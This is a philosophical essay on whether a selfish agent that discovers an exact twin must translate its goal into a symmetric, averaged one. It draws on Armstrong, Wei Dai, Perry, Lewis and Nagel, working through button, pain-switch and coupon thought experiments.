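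Chang and colleagues also bound how much the shortcut can change the value of the best course of action. If averaging leaves the transitions alone and changes the reward by at most $\epsilon$ at any step, that value changes by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor applied to each later step. For the goal "A gets the prize", $\epsilon$ is 1/2, because averaging changes the reward by that much when only one occupant has a prize. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 5, which is half of the most that A could ever collect. The bound is this large even if the rooms match perfectly, because the asymmetry is in the goal. Small differences between the rooms, such as a scratch on the wall, add almost nothing to the bound.

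### One twin gets a button

So far the rooms differed slightly from the start, but twins can also begin exactly alike and then have different things happen to them. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, then offers the chosen twin a button. If that twin presses it, they lose 1 and the other twin gains 2.

An agent with the averaged goal presses, since the average rises by $(-1+2)/2=1/2$. What a selfish agent does depends on when someone asks it. Before the toss, each twin has an equal chance of being the one who pays and the one who receives, so the plan "whoever gets the button presses it" is worth

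$$\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(2)=\tfrac12$$

to each of them. (The plan has to bind both. A promise that bound only A would cost A half a unit on average and bring it nothing.) After the toss, the twin with the button knows that pressing will cost it 1, and it refuses. With similarity weights, pressing changes the agent's utility by $(2s-1)/(1+s)$, so it presses when $s$ exceeds 1/2.

Whether the toss breaks the symmetry depends on when the model starts. A model that includes the toss is still symmetric, because the coin was as likely to choose B as A. If the agent translates its goal once, before the toss, it gets the average and keeps it. If it instead goes back to its old selfish goal after every observation and translates that goal again, its new model starts with A holding the button. Swapping A and B no longer leaves the model unchanged, so the translation gives "A's welfare". An agent that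 retranslates in this way will press if it has to decide before the toss and refuse if it decides afterwards, just like an agent that never averaged.

Similarity weights only slow this down. Suppose different experiences make the twins less alike, so that $s$ falls by a tenth every year, and the machine makes a new offer each year to a randomly chosen twin. In the seventh year $s$ drops below 1/2 and both twins stop pressing. Each then loses half a unit a year in expectation, compared with a plan to keep pressing forever. At the start both would have wanted to commit to that plan, and they could have predicted exactly when they would abandon it.

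Linking their decisions can help selfish twins here, even though they are no longer identical once one of them has the button. Armstrong (2011) notes that the few principles that settle problems with identical agents fail when the agents differ, and introduces self-confirming linkings to cover those cases too. The twins could adopt the linking "whichever of us gets the button will press it", and judge it by the coin's original odds even after the toss. Armstrong defends the theory by the gains it makes possible, but doesn't claim it is the ideal account of rational choice. The expected gain here is half a unit each, available only to twins who will really press. A selfish twin already holding the button may still object that pressing it brings only a loss.

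### Jack and Roger learn their names

In 2014 a critic showed Armstrong a case in which an agent changes its mind after learning something that shouldn't matter. The case uses the same incubator, coupon and odds as before, but replaces Beauty and Snow White with Jack and Roger. At first, neither knows his own name. In every world, each cares about his own happiness, averaged over the people he might be, for all he knows.

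Before anyone learns a name, the agent averages over one person on heads and two on tails, so it pays up to £1/2 for the coupon, as averaging agents usually do. If it learns that it is Jack, it can rule out the world with only Roger, and each remaining world contains exactly one person who could be "me". It then values the coupon as the physically selfish Beauty did and pays up to £2/3. The result is the same if it learns that it is Roger. The agent knows in advance that it will learn one of these names and that either will raise its price to £2/3, yet until it does, it refuses to pay 55p.

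A bookmaker can take money from such an agent. Before the agent learns its name, it will sell a coupon for 55p because it values the coupon at 50p. After learning its name, it will buy the coupon back for 65p. Every agent that exists loses 10p, however the coin landed.

Armstrong first answered that linked decisions remove the problem, since an agent that chose its policy in advance would stick to £1/2. The critic disagreed. Sticking to an earlier plan can make sense if a loss in one situation makes possible a gain in another, as with the button. But Jack would prefer that everyone paid up to £2/3, and he would have preferred the same had he turned out to be Roger, so sticking to £1/2 is worse by his own standards in both cases.

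Armstrong then proposed instead that the agent doesn't have a utility function over worlds. Before it learns its name, it counts what happens on heads at full value, whether Jack or Roger exists. Afterwards it counts only one of those worlds. A consistent agent that cared about only one of them would have counted an even mixture of the two at half value from the start, and would have paid £2/3 all along. The critic answered that the self-sampling assumption, a well-known rule for reasoning as if one were a random member of some group of observers, also leaves the coin at even odds and discards worlds in which the reasoner doesn't exist, so if the combination was incoherent, that rule was too. Armstrong readily accepted this, having already given up on assigning probabilities to such questions.

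Armstrong's diagnosis seems right, and it can be checked against an ordinary average. Suppose the agent wants to maximise the average gain of whoever exists, and goes on wanting this after it learns that it is Jack. It now thinks tails twice as likely as heads. But Jack's own coupon adds only $(1-x)/2$ to the average on tails, where he is one of two people, and it costs the full $x$ on heads. The two balance when

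$$2\cdot\frac{1-x}{2}=x,$$

which gives £1/2, the same price as before. So averaging doesn't cause the reversal. The trouble comes from working out afresh, after each observation, whom the average covers. The critic's complaint still has some force against a selfish agent, though, because Jack now knows perfectly well who he is and must go on caring about Roger to keep his price steady.

Armstrong pointed out that adding up the gains of one's possible selves doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose each coupon pays the other person instead of the buyer. Before they learn their names, people who add up the gains of everyone they might be will pay up to £2/3. Once Jack knows his name, the coupon can only cost him money, so he won't pay anything if he takes Roger's choice as fixed. Linked decisions do help here, because if Jack doesn't buy for Roger, Roger won't buy for Jack.

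### Freezing values or rewinding them

Jack changes his price because his concern shrinks as he learns more about himself. One of Wei Dai's three designs for a selfish agent works like this on purpose, with concern that starts with everyone and narrows with each observation. Under it, A and B care about each other until the toss. When the machine offers A the button, A sees something that B doesn't, stops caring about B and refuses to press.

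Wei Dai calls this design reflectively inconsistent, and says the same of an agent whose utility depends only on its own perceptions. As evidence he cites counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a predictor tosses a coin and on tails asks the agent for money. On heads, it pays the agent a larger sum, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Agents of both kinds refuse to pay once they see tails, though beforehand they would have wanted to be agents that pay. A selfish twin with the button is in a similar position. It has to pay 1 because of how a coin landed, and would have received 2 if the coin had landed the other way.

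The remaining design has a fixed goal that contains a detailed description of the agent, and it is stable because observations can't change that goal. But Wei Dai doubts that people started out this way, because nobody is born with a description of themselves in their brain. He thinks selfish humans may have one of the two unstable designs, or may have started with one and later fixed their values in place.

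An agent whose concern shrinks with each observation can become stable by freezing its current values. Judged by its present goal, keeping that goal is the best choice. If A does this before the toss, it will care about B permanently and will press the button. If A waits until it is holding the button, it will freeze a goal that excludes B and will never press. Whether A presses depends entirely on when it happened to consider freezing its values, just as whether an agent went on averaging depended on the order in which it discovered its twin and the scratch.

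Wei Dai suggests that an AI would freeze its values because it judges its decision procedure by that same procedure. People can step back further and decide that it was a mistake to let observations change their values in the first place. They would then want to restore their earlier values, but someone who goes all the way back to before the first observation is no longer selfish. Wei Dai also considers keeping the unstable values, on the ground that people may simply care about having a decision procedure that isn't too alien to them. He doesn't choose between the three options.

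For A and B, freezing makes the goal depend on an accident of timing. Rewinding removes that dependence, but it doesn't lead to the orbit average either. If A rewinds to just before the toss, it cares about itself and B. If it rewinds to before it had observed anything, it cares about everyone, including people in rooms unlike its own. To average over exactly its twins, A has to stop at a point where it and its twins had seen the same things and nobody else had, and it needs a reason for stopping there.

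## Accepting the group-level goal or rejecting the demand for invariance

The derivation of invariance is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its four premises: that the translation depends only on structure, that a symmetry exchanges the twins, that nothing in the link between the models favours one of them, and that the goal is a single function of uncentred worlds. Someone who finds all four obvious will conclude that an agent can't remain selfish after discovering it has a twin, but someone who is surer of caring about their own pain than of any of the premises will treat the derivation as a reductio and conclude that a premise is false because the four together imply something absurd.

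### A pain that can be passed on

Suppose a fair coin picks A or B to suffer a severe pain of size 10. The chosen twin can press a switch that passes the pain to the other, who then suffers a slightly greater pain of size 11. The model includes the toss, so exchanging the twins is still a symmetry. The coin picks A.

A presses if it wants to avoid its own pain, but not if it wants to keep the twins' average pain low, because pressing raises the average from 5 to 5.5.

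The case against pressing doesn't require averaging. Suppose A's goal is invariant and depends only on who suffers how much. Then it is exactly as bad for A to suffer 10 while B is fine as for B to suffer 10 while A is fine. If extra pain for one twin always makes things worse when it helps nobody, it is also better for B to suffer 10 than 11. So A should keep the pain, and the same would be true if B's pain were only 10.001. An invariant goal can avoid this result only by violating the condition about extra pain, as the best-off rule does. That rule counts only the twin who is fine, so it ranks pressing and not pressing equally.

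This fills a gap McFadzean deliberately leaves. McFadzean correctly says that the theorem against egoism implies neither a rule for aggregating welfare nor a duty to care equally about everyone, but A should act the same way here under almost any sensible invariant goal.

Another reason many people would refuse to press is that it seems wrong to inflict pain on someone. To set that aside, we can reverse the default, so that B will suffer 11 unless A steps in and suffers 10 instead. Invariance now requires A to volunteer. Volunteering is easy to admire, but it is harder to believe that A has misunderstood something if A declines.

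### Reasons to accept the result

People who accept the result say that an A who presses is confused. Given a full description of the two rooms, including who is in pain, "A is in pain and B isn't" differs from "B is in pain and A isn't" only in its letters, which the modeller chose. On this view, a preference between the two descriptions doesn't correspond to any difference in the world. McFadzean therefore calls egoism a semantic error rather than a moral failure, because the agent has mistaken its own point of view for a feature of the world.

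The weakness of this argument is that the twins are indiscernible only until the coin lands. Afterwards one hurts and the other doesn't, and each can tell whether it is the one hurting. A is choosing between hurting and not hurting, rather than between two labels for one painful scene. An uncentred description leaves that difference out. Concluding that the difference doesn't matter requires assuming the fourth premise again, that only uncentred descriptions count.

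A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* suggests another kind of mistake. Perhaps people's values aren't selfish, and they merely act on an unexamined assumption that other people's experiences are less real than their own. Correcting that belief would change their behaviour without changing their goal. A twin is a good test case, because A can hardly doubt that a brain exactly like its own feels pain as it does. If A knows this and still wants to press, the false belief can't explain why. The commenter also suspects that whether people "really" are egoists, or altruists with a false belief, is partly a moral question that neuroscience alone could not settle.

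Armstrong's argument is about stability. A selfish causal decision theorist about to be copied would want the copies to be less selfish, so that each would give up 1 unit of pleasure for itself to give the other copy 2. In the pain case, an agent about to be split into A and B expects to suffer 5 if the copy that gets the switch leaves it alone and 5.5 if that copy presses it. The agent also knows that either copy, if selfish, would press it.

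Armstrong concludes that most selfish utilities are unstable in this way, while many that don't mention "me" are stable. His remedies include adopting a goal that values all copies equally, as averaging does, and making a binding commitment before the copying, which leaves the goal unchanged. The instability is therefore a reason to do something in advance, but not necessarily to adopt averaging.

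Stability is also a poor test of whether a goal is reasonable. Armstrong imagines someone who regards their self at every later moment as a stranger and cares nothing for any of them. This person might step off a cliff, believing that someone else will hit the ground. Few people would consider this goal better than ordinary prudence, but it is stable by the person's own standards, so the argument from stability gives them no reason to change it.

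### Whether an updateless agent can be selfish

Wei Dai thinks that updateless decision theory is incompatible with indexical values, because an updateless agent fixes its utility function before it observes anything. Two copies of such an agent agree on how much weight to give each copy's welfare, whereas two copies of an ordinary selfish person each care more about themselves.

The weights have to stay the same whatever the agent observes, but, as Wei Dai points out, they don't have to be equal. Suppose both twins give A's pain a weight of 0.9 and B's a weight of 0.1, and each twin learns its letter after the toss. If the coin picks A, both want A to press, because a pain of 11 for B counts as 1.1 and a pain of 10 for A counts as 9. If it picks B, both want B to put up with the pain, because a pain of 10 for B counts as 1 and a pain of 11 for A counts as 9.9. Updateless decision theory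 thus guarantees the fourth premise, but the symmetry is needed to make the weights equal.

The incompatibility counts against selfishness only if the theory is right, and Wei Dai isn't sure that it is. One reason for doubt is a problem called Bomb, in which a person has to take one of two boxes. Left is free and Right costs \$100. A very reliable predictor has already simulated the person and put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right. The person sees a bomb in Left. Wei Dai supposes that the simulation sees a bomb too, so anyone who sees the bomb might be either the simulation or the real person.

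An updateless agent takes Left, because if the simulation does so, the real person will almost certainly find no bomb and save \$100. An indexically selfish person takes Right. They reason that if they are the simulation, they will cease to exist as soon as they choose, so they have nothing at stake, and that if they are real, Left will burn them.

A reader objected that this person would have been glad, before opening their eyes, to commit to Left. Wei Dai agreed, but replied that the person had made no such commitment, and that he didn't know what to say to someone who then takes Right, unless their values can be shown to be wrong. The reader proposed that the person could become updateless from that moment on, with a fixed goal that counts only copies who failed to commit and have seen the bomb. Wei Dai answered that this person would then be selfish in some other, perhaps alien way, rather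 than in the indexical sense, and might want to think for much longer before agreeing to the change.

He has also suggested that a selfish AI might decline to change because it might find a way to cooperate with copies whose goals conflict with its own, or because it might simply value being selfish. Another commenter doubted that the second reason makes sense before the AI is copied. An original that wanted each copy to care only about itself would have to care more about its copies' motives than about what happens to them. This is a good objection for an agent about to be copied, but A and B may never have had an original. Wei Dai concludes that until people understand whether selfishness is right or wrong, it is hard to argue that updateless decision theory must be correct.

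Accepting the result means keeping all four premises and giving up the conviction that A has a special reason to avoid its own agony. That is a lot to give up, and accepting the result also has an odd consequence, since A would have to suffer 10 to spare B 11, but not if B's wall had a scratch on it.

### Wants that need an "I"

John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that he was that shopper, and he stopped to straighten the sack in his cart. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, argues that only a belief he would express with "I" explains why he stopped. He could have believed "John Perry is making a mess" without knowing that he was John Perry, and every other description of him has the same defect. If he had seen himself in a mirror without recognising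 himself, he could have pointed and truly said "he is making a mess", and then walked faster to catch the man.

A's fear of the pain works in the same way. Suppose that after the toss both occupants hear over a loudspeaker that A was picked. Neither knows its letter, so neither becomes more or less worried. Then A learns from a note under its door that it is A. It now has a great deal to worry about, although it has learned nothing more about the uncentred world. Averaging the goal greatly changes an agent that wanted to avoid its own pain, because a twin with the averaged goal would be equally calm before and after reading the note.

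Lewis discusses a similar problem that W. V. Quine raised about a cat. The cat is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. Some possible world contains one such cat safe on a roof and another just like it in a dog's jaws, so it is unclear whether the cat wants this world or fears it. Quine considered marking a point inside one cat in each world, so that the cat wants the worlds where the marked cat is on the roof. He didn't adopt this, but Lewis did much the same by letting wants be about centred worlds. If even a cat's wants need a marked individual, it is hard to see the marker as a confusion that a clever agent would outgrow.

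Lewis also imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. Both like the world as it is, and neither cares which god he is. If one of them started to care, he would want something more, but it would not be a further fact about the world. The indifferent gods resemble a twin with the averaged goal, so Lewis's account allows for such a twin, but it equally allows for a god who cares which mountain he lives on.

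Supposing a second world in which the gods have traded places doesn't help, because a god might know which of the two worlds is his and still not know which mountain he is on. For the twins, this means that "A's welfare" was never an exact translation of "my welfare" either, though A would choose the same actions under both goals.

This supports the charge that the translation replaces the goal instead of preserving it. De Blanc's method starts from a plain function of states, which no longer records whose welfare mattered, and the averaging then adds a concern for B that the agent never had. A defender can answer that an agent who believed it was alone never preferred itself to a twin either. That is true of the agent in the two-room story, but most selfish agents know about other people and already have a view about passing their pain on to one of them.

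Perry and Lewis reject the fourth premise in different ways. Lewis says that both twins want the same thing, the property of being free of pain, which one may have while the other lacks it. His reason is the case of Heimson, a madman who thinks he is David Hume. If Heimson's head matches Hume's in every way that bears on what he believes, Lewis thinks the two should count as believing the same thing, though Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. On this account a selfish goal can be a single function, but one of centred worlds.

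Perry instead separates the state a person is in from what the person believes. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state and will look in their own cart, but each has a belief about a different person. If wants work like beliefs, A and B are in the same state, and that state leads A to want A to be spared and B to want B to be spared. What each wants is an ordinary fact about one common world, which Perry prefers to a universe full of private perspectives. A defender of invariance may like this, because it moves the "I" out of what the agent values and into whatever makes it act. But the result is still two functions of uncentred worlds, and neither is invariant. To get a single function, the defender would have to assume that agents in the same state want the same outcome, and Perry's distinction is meant to avoid that assumption.

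Ruth Millikan, who proposed active self-names, argues against Perry in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, a revised version of a 1990 paper. She claims that acting in the world doesn't generally require agents to take account of the relation between a word like "I" and the thing it refers to. If she is right, A's goal could use an active self-name instead of "I", and the dispute would return to the third premise. Perry (2022) maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that there are, at least in the sense he intended.

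Giving up the fourth premise lets A keep its original goal. But a programmer can then no longer give both twins the same table of values for uncentred worlds, and the twins' goals conflict. Unless they link their decisions or make a binding promise, each presses when it gets the switch, and each expects to suffer 5.5 instead of 5.

### The older argument in ethics

Showing that people have irreducibly selfish wants doesn't show that those wants are reasonable. Moral philosophers have long debated whether they are, but for people in general rather than for the twins in the symmetry argument.

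R. M. Hare held that moral judgements must be universalizable. As *Hare's Error* quotes him, this means that a principle is governed by a universal quantifier, such as "everyone", and contains no individual constants, such as a person's name. The principle doesn't have to be simple or broad, so "never kill people except in self-defence" is as universal as "never kill people". This requirement excludes "everyone should spare A", much as invariance excludes "A's welfare".

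But the egoist has a good reply. Hare's rule doesn't exclude "everyone should pursue their own good", which applies to everyone and names nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines rational egoism as the claim that I ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises my self-interest. Anyone can say this about themselves. If A and B trade places, the principle stays the same and the actions it requires of them swap too. So Hare's rule, as stated, requires only equivariance, which a selfish goal already satisfies.

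Hare (1963), in *Freedom and Reason*, treats universalizability as a thesis of logic from which nothing substantially moral follows, so he wouldn't have been surprised that the rule achieves so little alone. According to Thomas Nagel, egoism is excluded by a further part of Hare's view, that a moral judgement depends on what one would want to happen, considering the matter from every point of view. Asking instead what one thinks people have reason to do gives a different answer in the pain case. Someone considering both twins' points of view would want the pain of 10 to happen rather than the pain of 11. An egoist would say that the twin with the switch has reason to press it, whichever twin that is. Requiring an answer to the question of what one would want to happen, from every point of view, is the ethical counterpart of the fourth premise.

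Nagel once tried to argue from universal reasons to impersonal ones. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he defined a reason as a predicate $R$ such that, for every person $x$ and every event $\phi$, if $R$ is true of $\phi$, then $x$ has some reason to promote $\phi$ (as given in *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent Neutral Relative Distinction*). If the predicate mentions $x$, as "is in $x$'s interest" does, philosophers now call the reason agent-relative. "Reduces the pain in the world" doesn't mention $x$, so it gives everyone the same aim and is agent-neutral.

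In *The Reasons We Can Share*, Korsgaard (1993) sets out the main idea of Nagel's argument. When I think of myself from the outside, as one person among others who are equally real, my reasons still seem to have force. If a stranger torments me, I not only dislike it but resent it, and resentment involves the thought that my dislike gives the stranger a reason to stop. I am merely somebody to the stranger, so I must think that anybody's pain gives others a reason to act, and therefore that B's pain gives me one.

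A consistent egoist can reject the step about resentment. If B had got the switch, A would have hated what came next, but it would have expected B to press the switch and thought that B had every reason to. Between exact twins this attitude is sincere, because A knows what B would do from knowing what it would do itself.

Nagel later gave up the claim that only impersonal reasons are acceptable. In a postscript to the book, which Korsgaard quotes, he says the argument shows that an impersonal reason corresponds to every personal one, but that personal reasons may keep some independent force. He retreated further in his 1979 lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*, where he says that agent-relative reasons are objective too, because someone outside a person's point of view can understand them. My wish to become a first-rate pianist gives me a reason to practise, but gives other people very little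 reason to care whether I do. Nagel compares insisting that every real reason must be agent-neutral to insisting that all of reality must be physical.

The retreat does not extend to pain. Nagel imagines a burned man in hospital who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, but asks how the groans from the next bed could give him any reason to want one for his neighbour. Nagel calls the question crazy, since pain is awful whoever has it. If only the sufferer had a reason to want it gone, I would have a reason to take an aspirin without there being any reason for me to have one. Nagel thinks the egoist must accept this consequence. He doesn't claim that the egoist's position is inconsistent, only that it isn't credible.

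His example of a hard choice is a single dose of painkiller that you could take yourself or give to a stranger whose pain is much worse. He says you should give it away. It doesn't follow that A should keep a pain of 10 to spare B 11, because Nagel says only that the value of pain is agent-neutral "at least in part". Suppose A's pain of 10 gives everyone a reason of strength 10 to end it, and gives A an additional reason of strength $10r$. A then presses if $10+10r$ is greater than 11, which requires only that $r$ exceed 0.1. To keep the painkiller from a stranger in twice as much pain, $r$ would have to exceed 1. A modest preference for oneself is enough to disagree with invariance about the switch while agreeing with Nagel about the painkiller. (If pressing counts as maltreating B, Nagel has another category of agent-relative reason, which may forbid it.)

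Nagel's argument about pain doesn't rely on symmetry. The neighbour in the next bed is not a twin, and his pain would matter just as much if he were. If the argument works, A should care about everyone in pain, and an average over exact twins alone is far too narrow. *The Decline of Egoism*, by Shaver, discusses the arguments made against egoism after Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher who thought it undefeated. Most were poor, but Shaver defends one similar to Nagel's, that some facts other than my own interest can justify an action or make it right. On this view, B's agony is itself a reason not to press, whether or not B is a copy of A.

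Korsgaard gives a reason to doubt that even impersonal concern leads to an average. She distinguishes values that exist independently of anyone's interests from values that people create by coming to share one another's ends. If values are of the second kind, everything good is good for someone. My happiness is good for me and yours is good for you, but the total isn't good for anybody, so there is no reason to maximise it. A and B could still share a reason without having a group-level goal. Before the toss, they might agree that whoever gets the pain should keep it, because each expects to suffer less that way.

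### Selfishness as an unfinished definition

Armstrong thinks the question of what a selfish agent must want after duplication has no answer. He gives the example of an ordinary selfish goal, valuing the happiness of all his future selves while expecting them to form a single line through time and change only slowly. This goal covers everyday life but doesn't specify what to value if the line divides or a duplicate appears. "Selfish" is like "featherless biped", a partial definition that people mistake for a complete one, and it can legitimately be extended in more than one way.

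In the pain case, A presses if its goal is extended to value the body that holds it, but not if the goal is extended to value everyone with A's psychology equally. Neither extension contradicts anything A wanted before it learned about B.

An extension may even look untidy. Armstrong takes up an old puzzle about a student who becomes a lawyer and then an old woman. The lawyer remembers being the student, and the old woman remembers being the lawyer but has forgotten being the student. If memory makes someone the same person, the old woman both is and isn't the student. The paradox disappears if the example describes only whom each stage cares about. The student can care about all three stages, while the old woman cares only about the lawyer and herself. Armstrong calls this pattern inelegant but not ridiculous.

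This position gives up the first premise. The old goal and the two models no longer determine the translated goal, because the agent also has to decide what it cares about in cases it never considered. The drawback is that de Blanc's programmer can no longer leave the translation to an automatic procedure. Two agents with the same history, old goal and new model could reach different goals without either making a mistake.

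Humans may not need to worry about this. In *Never forget where you came from*, Moore and Gottlieb summarise Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity isn't what matters, which relies on cases such as a machine that copies a traveller and leaves the original alive. They ask why a theory of rational self-concern should cover such cases when one that covers realistic lives might be good enough, especially if the machines are impossible. That reply is reasonable for creatures nobody can copy, but it doesn't help an agent that has just discovered an identical copy of itself. Moore and Gottlieb also ask whether the answers change when the traveller is an AI system.

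A commenter on Armstrong's argument accepts that the everyday cases leave several extensions open, but denies that the extensions must be equally good. For example, two early humans who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds may argue about whether a penguin is one, since it doesn't fly. Their disagreement doesn't prove that there is no best answer.

Biologists eventually settled the penguin's case by asking what the undisputed birds had in common besides flying. We can try the same with selfishness. Another commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* gives the plainest account, which is that you are connected only to your own nervous system, so you feel only your own pains and tend to care only about those. Armstrong's evolutionary account is similarly that genes gain when their carrier protects the future body that its present choices most affect, so even a genetically identical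 twin matters less than oneself. The origin of selfishness is good evidence of what the attitude is, which is the question here, though Parfit warned that explaining why people have an attitude doesn't justify it.

By this standard, the extension on which A presses is the better continuation of ordinary selfishness. Armstrong comes close to saying this. When a commenter asked how to value a world that contains several candidates for "me", he answered that the simplest extension favours whichever physical being the goal resides in, because the agent can then care about itself without first having to locate itself. He added that intuitions break down in such situations, so any choice is somewhat arbitrary. The standard is less useful when a single body divides, because the original's choices affect both resulting bodies. But it gives a fairly clear answer for A and B, who each have one nervous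 system and one future.
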